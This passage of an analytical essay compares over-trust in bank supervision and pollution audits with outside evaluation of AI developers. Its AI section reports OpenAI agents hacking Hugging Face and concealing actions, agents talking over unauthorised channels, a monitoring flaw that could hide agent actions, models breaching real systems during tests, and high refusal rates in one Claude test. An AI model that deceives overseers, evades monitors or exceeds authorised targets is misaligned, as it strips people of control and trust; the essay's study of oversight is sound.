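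When these banks lent to the same firm in the same year, their estimates were on average 22% to 29% lower where they counted towards capital. The banks were estimating the same thing, but a low figure saved capital only where the estimate counted towards it.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans with lower risk estimates were riskier than estimated. They charged more interest on those loans, and their losses on them were at least as large as on the others. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts. They could do this for only a small part of their sample, but those loans looked similar to the rest.

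The table sorts the loans that counted towards capital into four equal groups, from the safest to the riskiest according to the banks.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
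| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. They understated risk most for apparently safe borrowers, where a small change in the estimate reduces the capital required by the formula the most. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks.

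The same banks' estimates for loans still outside the new system didn't show this bias, which suggests that it wasn't just the effect of Germany's recession during the study making honest forecasts look too low. Estimates for existing borrowers barely moved when their loans came under the new rules, so the banks hadn't simply marked down their old loans. The understatement was worse in loans made after the reform, for which supervisors had no earlier figure to compare. The models allow for judgement about such things as the quality of a firm's management, and a bank can omit its bad impressions without falsifying anything.

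American data show a similar pattern. When several banks share one large loan, each must estimate the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared such estimates from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. The banks that consistently reported less risk tended to have less capital. Estimates from a low-capital and a high-capital bank could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

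When Plosser and Santos followed individual banks over time, a bank's estimates fell as its capital fell, which permanent optimism at low-capital banks can't explain. Those banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. Plosser and Santos's 2018 article reached the same conclusions.

### Whether the supervisors were too trusting

Both studies measure bias in the bank's estimate, not over-trust by the supervisor. The German supervisors weren't credulous. They required a bank to have used a model internally for at least three years, and they withheld approval when dissatisfied with the results. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them, and supervisors lacked the staff to examine them all at once.

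Once supervisors had approved a bank's model, the rules based the bank's capital requirement on its own estimates, whether or not any official believed them. The over-trust in this case was mainly in the rules, whose designers knew that banks would gain from low estimates but relied on approval and annual checks to prevent them. Behn and colleagues note that the next version of the agreement, Basel III, limits how far banks can reduce their requirements this way.

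The authorities could also have noticed the problem from the central bank's register, which from 2008 contained different banks' estimates for the same firms, and later their losses. These figures came from banks, so they weren't fully independent, but rival lenders had no shared reason to understate a particular borrower's risk to the same degree. Neither study shows whether supervisors compared these figures at the time, or what they concluded if they did.

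Comparing lenders' reports could also stop working once the lenders know about it. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank might then report what it expects other banks to report, rather than what it thinks of the loan.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

To study supervisors themselves, researchers need to know how someone else would have judged the same bank. American banks can choose a state or a national charter and may pick the supervisor they expect to be gentler, so comparing banks under different supervisors isn't enough. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found a way around this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014.

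A state-chartered bank in the United States has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. A 1994 law let the state and federal supervisors take turns examining a bank, usually every 12 or 18 months, to spare it two examinations in the same year. The turns follow the calendar, so neither supervisor should systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

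Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It covers capital, the quality of the bank's assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market movements. Leaving out some refinements, the researchers fitted this equation:

rating = the bank's usual level + the level for that quarter + c × F

F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes national booms and recessions. That leaves c as the average difference between a federal and a state rating of the same bank.

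In about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners' ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state examiners' ratings. A gap of that size would arise if federal examiners gave a rating one point worse about one time in ten and otherwise agreed with the state. The gap is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings. Federal agencies made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

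Banks also reported slightly more bad loans, slightly lower profits and more capital after a federal examination, and some began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners were due. The increase in bad loans was only about 3% of the usual level, but it is the closest the study comes to showing over-trust, because it suggests that state examiners had accepted some loan classifications that federal examiners would not. It is equally possible that the state examiners doubted those classifications but let them stand.

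### Whether the harsher rating was right

CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, objected strongly to an early version of the study. It said that state and federal examiners share their findings throughout, so the examinations aren't independent, and that nobody should presume a harsher rating is correct. State supervisors know local conditions and can often get a bank to fix a problem without downgrading it. The association was defending its members, but its point about harshness is good. Its point about coordination is weaker, because conferring should bring the examiners' ratings closer together, and the gap between them appeared anyway.

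Agarwal and colleagues looked at later outcomes to find out whether federal or state ratings were more accurate. The gap between the two ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks that the federal agencies had rated more harshly than the state were also more likely to become "problem banks" later, by about 40% for a typical difference in the size of the gap.

This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, a problem bank is one with a rating of 4 or 5, so the outcome comes from the same supervisors whose judgement is in question, and a federal agency that is always severe would alone produce some of the pattern. Second, a regional slump could both cause failures and make state supervisors lenient. The researchers say that they can't read these results as strictly causal and that the ideal number of problem banks isn't zero.

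State supervisors often upgraded banks that federal agencies had downgraded. They would have had no reason to do this if alternation were an efficient arrangement with the state as junior partner, in which a light check is followed by a thorough one or a friendly examiner learns what a stern one can't. When banks moved from joint examinations to alternating ones, their ratings improved by 0.08 points compared with similar national banks, and they reported fewer bad loans. Supervision apparently became more lenient when the tougher supervisor came only half the time.

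### Capture, local jobs or a shortage of skill

The researchers tested three explanations for the states' leniency. The first was that state supervisors care more about the local economy than federal supervisors do. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider, the largest effect of any they considered. Falling house prices also widened the gap.

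The second explanation was that state departments lacked the resources to spot trouble. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings somewhat closer to the federal ones. Budget size and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, so skill seems to have mattered more than staffing.

The third possible explanation was capture in the crude sense, through corruption or the hope of a job in the industry. Rates of official corruption and rankings of government integrity didn't predict which states were lenient. If examiners went easy on banks because they hoped to work there, lenient states should have lost more of their examiners to finance, but they lost fewer. A 2012 abstract listed capture by the industry among the causes, but in the published version Agarwal and colleagues found "no support for regulator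 self-interest".

The gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average, which is harder to explain. State departments charge banks for supervision and large banks pay more, so this could reflect financial dependence. But it could also reflect that large banks employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to another charter.

None of this evidence tests Kwak's idea of cultural capture. Conviction rates and job moves don't show whether an examiner identifies with bankers, looks up to them or dislikes disappointing them. Official ratings also don't show why unemployment has the effect it does. A state supervisor might see that a bank is weak but spare it to protect local jobs, which is a policy choice, not over-trust. Or she might dread the closure so much that she persuades herself the bank will recover.

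The three banking studies together suggest that an outside source of information restrains both the firm that reports and the official who judges, though each result has other possible explanations. German banks seem to have understated risk less for the few borrowers with a public credit rating. Low risk estimates from weakly capitalised American banks were concentrated among borrowers without publicly traded shares. State and federal supervisors disagreed less about banks whose shares were publicly traded.

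### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The strongest evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the arrangement at random. The state requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the regulator. Normally the plant picks the auditor and negotiates and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client.

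*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 plants. About half kept the ordinary audit system. At the others, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then re-measured the same pollutants at the same points at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

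Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. The true share was 59%, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations in response, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

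Some auditors worked in both systems during the same period. They reported more honestly at the plants in the new system while continuing to understate pollution at their ordinary clients, which is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports. Because these auditors knew how to measure smoke correctly, the trial isn't a study of sincere over-trust. They also had much less room to persuade themselves about a chimney reading than the laboratory participants had about company valuations.

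The trial also doesn't show what the regulator believed. An official who accepted the ordinary reports as accurate would have over-trusted them, since so many readings just under the limit should have looked suspicious. The new system changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the re-checks.

### Experience and familiarity

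Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill partly separated an auditor's general experience from familiarity with one client in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. More experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations, but auditors reported fewer at a factory they had visited before. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit, as in Gujarat.

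These auditors were not assigned at random, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory has corrected them or learned where she looks. Still, the results agree with the finding that state bank examiners with more years in the job were less lenient. General experience seems to help, but it is doubtful whether repeated contact with the same firm does.

In financial auditing, the evidence that long relationships weaken scrutiny is mixed. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no increase after many years. A new auditor doesn't yet know where a company's accounts are weak, which could explain the early fraud, but companies that intend to commit fraud may also be more likely to change auditors.

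American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, even if the audit firm stays. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) studied these handovers in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from the American audit regulator. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner improved them. Five years may be too short for harmful familiarity to develop, so these findings don't show that partners could safely stay longer.

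China has a similar rule, with more favourable results. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used unusual data on the corrections auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last. The departing partner knew the client as well as ever but also knew that a successor would soon read the file. At least part of the benefit therefore came from expecting a second reader, and an auditor could have a second reader while staying with the client and keeping what she has learned.

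### Remedies with causal support

The best-supported remedy here is to change who selects and pays the checker and to add random re-checks. In a randomised trial, this changed the plants' behaviour as well as the auditors' reports. It should work best where the checker knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. Changing who pays would help less with an examiner who sincerely believes a bank, though she might learn from re-checks that she was wrong.

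Evidence from the alternating examinations supports using a second supervisor with no stake in the local economy. It shows causal effects on ratings and banks' accounts, but doesn't show that the tougher ratings prevented failures. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) offers stronger evidence that supervision itself restrains banks. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff didn't follow. The institutions it oversaw then grew faster and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere.

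More frequent inspection doesn't always help, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment in Gujarat in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants, but pollution hardly fell. The regulator's staff were already focusing their visits on the worst polluters, and the extra visits, which followed a fixed schedule, mostly went to plants that polluted less.

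Bank examiners' judgement is worth keeping, though it varies a great deal from one person to another. In *Noisy Experts?* (2024), Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais and colleagues found that a bank's rating depended partly on which examiner it got, and that examiners based about half of the rating on their opinion of the bank's management. Replacing examiners with a simple formula made predictions of a bank's health worse, but moderately limiting how far they could depart from the formula improved the predictions.

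## Evaluators, regulators and laboratories with inside access to AI developers

Most outsiders who examine AI developers need the developer's invitation, whereas the law requires banks to open their books to examiners. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave six researchers from METR computers, office space and access to its internal systems. METR is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a resident examiner reports to an agency that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

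### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR's researchers can now use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

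METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic also plans a middle tier, whose members will see less but can publish without its approval, and a bottom tier, whose members need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

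Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge in September by promising evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

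Apollo's terms are the best documented. It will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

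OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

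The other three assessors have different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI to debug them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may do this very well, but it will be partly judging training that it helped to improve, a position that financial auditors rightly avoid.

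Government evaluators have also mostly depended on invitations. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both built their testing programmes on voluntary agreements with developers. They have still published unwelcome results. In 2024, under earlier names, they tested an Anthropic model before its release and reported that publicly known techniques could get round its built-in safeguards.

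The European Commission is in a stronger position because, since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, ask for source code, and fine a provider that refuses. But the power to demand documents is most useful to a regulator that knows which ones to ask for, as the SEC's experience with Lehman Brothers showed.

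American state law requires much less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law didn't require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers death, injury and certain catastrophic risks, and the break-in happened during a test.

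### Four reviews compared

METR has described its working arrangements in enough detail to compare four of its reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on the July break-in, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety group.

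The third review, a trial of embedded evaluation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times covered it in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The fourth review, published in November, measured how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | Anthropic's risk argument (May) | OpenAI agents' attack (August) | OpenAI's monitoring (October) | Speed of progress at Anthropic (November) |
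|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the data? | Anthropic, plus METR's own tests of the model | OpenAI | The evaluators, by attacking the system | Anthropic, plus METR's interviews |
| Who set the scope? | Anthropic's report supplied the claims | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed seven questions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Did METR take a fee? | No | No, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits | No | No |
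| Who controlled publication? | METR published its original and updated reviews | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so |
| Did METR form its view first? | No | It finished without seeing OpenAI's report, but had interviewed its researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
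| Where did it disagree? | It found the evidence inadequate | It hadn't seen OpenAI's conclusions | It found flaws in the system | It reached a higher estimate than Anthropic had published |

The May review is the best evidence that an evaluator with inside access can resist a developer's estimate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought the survey too small and too crude to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release.

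For earlier reviews, however, METR had read a draft critique of Anthropic's report by one of the company's own teams (METR 2025; METR 2026), and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists such a critique among the evidence it considered. An internal critic can show an outsider where an argument is weak, but if METR and the internal team agree, their agreement doesn't amount to two independent opinions. METR published its original review beside the updated one, which helps because readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic made changes.

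### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the three investigators to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but not whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

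The free credits are small beside METR's other funding, although they look like a conflict of interest. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months, and the credits' $400,000 value is less than 1% of that. OpenAI also gave METR things it couldn't buy elsewhere, including the agents' private records, a version of OpenAI's model without its usual cybersecurity restrictions, and permission to process text ten times as fast as on the first visit.

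The investigators checked whether the transcripts OpenAI gave them were complete. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that some were missing, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search and gave them 1,196 more, including some duplicates. The investigators then picked 100 random messages from a log of the agents' messages to each other and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the log, but comparing the two would probably have revealed a large gap in either.

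Their reliance on AI to read the transcripts is more troubling. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, which was too much for three people to read. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made this model, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running it. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

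An investigator who reads a file through the developer's own model has privileged information but gives up some control over how it is interpreted. Wijk and colleagues warned that the model might have made their picture of the agents too charitable, and that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They checked samples by hand, though this was difficult because the material was so hard to follow. They could have had another company's model read the transcripts too, but only if OpenAI had allowed it.

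In a footnote, the investigators also explain that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is rare written evidence of the pressure not to challenge a partner, but it concerns what the investigators were willing to publish, and nothing in it suggests that they believed OpenAI's account more than the evidence justified.

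### Disagreement as evidence

The monitoring trial depended much less on OpenAI's explanations. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system, and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. If an evaluator gets past a monitor, the developer can't easily explain the result away. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators said they hadn't verified this, so a reader who treats the fixes as independently confirmed would be over-trusting OpenAI.

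For the November study, METR had data from inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate rests on benchmark scores that Anthropic combined into its own version of a public index. METR also drew on interviews and informal polls, in which staff with the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In its May review, METR had warned that people answer such questions unreliably.

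METR described how it might be wrong. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR cautioned that the speed-up may apply only to tasks with clear answers, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

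It is hard to say whether METR deferred to Anthropic here. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* remarks that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, so it moved towards what the company had been saying. But the team did so after examining Anthropic's internal scores, and its estimate ended up above the company's published ones, which were at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. Cotra went further, judging from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

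Anthropic's incentives don't settle the matter either. Faster progress is alarming, and the company was calling for a slowdown. But it was also about to go public, and investors may like a company whose products improve twice as fast. American officials had the same difficulty reading Israel's motives in 1973.

Anyone outside the company must instead decide how far to trust METR. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, but conceded that "we redacted a lot". He argued that the missing details would have helped other companies go faster. A German version of METR's statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, warns that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.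 METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to fit the evidence together. A minister who reads the report therefore has little data of her own to correct METR's mistakes.

McCandlish added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That is mildly reassuring, but both had studied the same internal data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data itself was accurate.

METR also refused to endorse a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon when it tested the model before its release in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please OpenAI could have published the most flattering figure.

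These disagreements count against the idea that METR habitually defers to developers. They don't show that evaluators in general resist deferring, because METR publishes far more about its methods than most. It is also easier to criticise a developer's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. In May METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning without rejecting its conclusion, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR's October review of another Anthropic risk report in similar terms. A run of reviews like these could mean that the models were low-risk, or that METR finds it hard to say otherwise. Researchers could tell the difference only if some models turned out to be dangerous.

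### What an independent evaluator would need

Proposals for better audits mostly ask for both deeper access and greater independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions, and to choose their own measures instead of merely confirming the ones the company prefers.

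Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. They described the lowest level as the best existing practice in January 2026 and said that nobody could yet achieve the top two. So a developer could still mislead the auditor at that time, even in a good audit.

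To protect independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 50% chance of missing a particular flaw. A company that picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting an auditor who misses it, but a company that could predict who would miss it could find such an auditor about 97% of the time. No real company can predict this perfectly, but one that sets different terms for each assessor, as OpenAI has, can influence what each is likely to find.

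Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain influence and perhaps income if developers adopted the paper's recommendations. The paper proposes a public body to oversee the auditors, which would partly address this conflict of interest. It also recommends finding ways to pay auditors without relying on the company under review, as the Gujarat trial did for pollution auditors.

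### How much access helps

More access improves some kinds of audit more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the depth of the auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its computing capacity. They measured how well the auditor performed with each combination.

When auditors estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, extra questions and computing capacity helped more than seeing inside the model. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting a developer who had secretly substituted the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies told by large language models, seeing one layer of those calculations brought most of the benefit. Seeing more didn't always help the auditor recognise unfamiliar kinds of lie, but extra computing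 capacity did.

Inside access was most useful in the job that involved a cheating developer, which is also the job closest to over-trust. A regulator choosing between asking more questions and looking deeper should therefore consider whether the developer might be manipulating the answers. An important limitation is that the experiment's auditors learned from thousands of examples for which the researchers knew the truth, and real auditors rarely have such examples. Two of the three jobs also used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose.

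Evaluators with access to a model may still lack control over the test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it depends on. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a project but didn't control its resources never achieved more than partial independence.

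Kenya's institute, for example, helped to write tasks for a joint test of AI agents in 2025 and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In the joint tests, the European Union's AI Office ran evaluations that others had designed. Kenya's institute and the AI Office could each miss errors in the parts of the work that other institutes controlled. If several governments then cite the joint result, they are all relying on the same test.

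By this standard, METR is more independent than its surroundings at OpenAI suggest, but less independent than its funding suggests. It can choose its methods and pay its own staff. However, it can't repeat its August investigation without OpenAI's records, and OpenAI had shut down the main model involved before the investigators could question it. Similarly, Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

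### Why deeper access also increases dependence

An outsider who can only send questions to a public model needs little help understanding the replies, but an embedded evaluator sees training records, monitoring alerts and millions of lines of text that the company's staff created for their own use. The evaluator has to ask the staff how they built each dataset, what they left out and what the labels mean.

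The investigators who visited OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, partly to find out how OpenAI had assembled the data. They still misread a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, taking it for a phase of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their deeper access let them catch a mistake that would have stayed in the report after a shorter visit, but it had also given them the confusing material they misread.

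Embedded evaluators also get to know the staff. Kwak's three sources of influence (identity, status and relationships) could apply to safety researchers working side by side in the same small field. There is no study of AI evaluators comparable to the one of factory auditors who returned to the same sites. Anthropic's arrangement was only weeks old when METR published its November report, and McCandlish said the work on that report was separate from the embedded programme.

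Apollo's rule about employees' statements will improve its evidence if it encourages Apollo to look for records that confirm what someone said. But if Apollo usually asks OpenAI for confirmation instead, its report will contain more of OpenAI's official interpretation and less of what employees say privately.

Reducing access isn't necessarily the solution. The most persuasive parts of METR's reviews came from work it used its access to do, such as recounting survey answers, tracing random messages and attacking a monitor. In each case the developer provided access but didn't interpret the result. Access is riskier when an evaluator uses it mostly to listen to briefings.

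### When the laboratory does the trusting

Developers also depend on other people's assurances. To find out whether a model can attack computer networks, a developer puts it in a test environment that is supposed to be isolated from real targets. Developers sometimes hire a contractor to build or run the environment, and then have to trust that it is isolated unless they test it themselves.

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents involving misconfigured test environments, some of them run by Irregular, an AI security testing company. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during such tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were doing what they were meant to do in a cybersecurity test, but against targets nobody had authorised.

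The public accounts don't establish that the laboratories over-trusted their contractor. They show that some environments were set up wrongly, but not what Irregular told each laboratory about isolation, or whether anyone at the laboratory relied on it. To apply the three tests, an investigator would need the handover documents for each environment, the laboratory's logs of what its models connected to, and a record of who read those logs and when. A laboratory that received a written assurance and ignored outside connections in its own logs may well have over-trusted the contractor. If it never looked at the logs, it was careless. A laboratory that had agreed to set up the connection itself can't blame an assurance from the contractor.

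The explanations that companies gave afterwards deserve the same scrutiny. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called its incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company later walked back this claim. A misconfigured environment explains how a model could reach a real target, but not why it continued if there were signs that the target was real. Misconfiguration is the more comfortable explanation for a company because a setting is easier to fix than a model's inclinations. But the letter was written for politicians, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's engineers believed.

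OpenAI's July incident shows that a laboratory can be wrong about isolation without relying on a contractor. No partner had assured OpenAI that its system was secure, and OpenAI failed to check its own assumption that it was. It meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to communicate through a shared software store that nobody had designed to separate users. According to OpenAI's presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Records of the problem therefore existed before the attack, although it isn't clear who had noticed them.

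A laboratory can easily test the assumption that an environment is sealed. Before the real test begins, it can run a harmless program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside address and a neighbouring agent. If either attempt succeeds, the environment isn't sealed, whatever the contractor or the laboratory's own engineers believe. If both fail, the result is less conclusive, because a capable model may find a route that the program didn't try.

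### Two laboratories test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. This gave each company something closer to a second opinion, and both published their results in August.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published some test results that were unflattering to the other company and some that were unflattering to itself. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

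The exchange is a good example of how to avoid over-trust because each company tested the other's models instead of relying on the other's estimates of them. The owner supplied the model, but the tester chose the questions and interpreted the answers. A rival also has less reason than a hired evaluator to be lenient, though the two companies needed each other's cooperation, and a harsh report might have ended the exchange.

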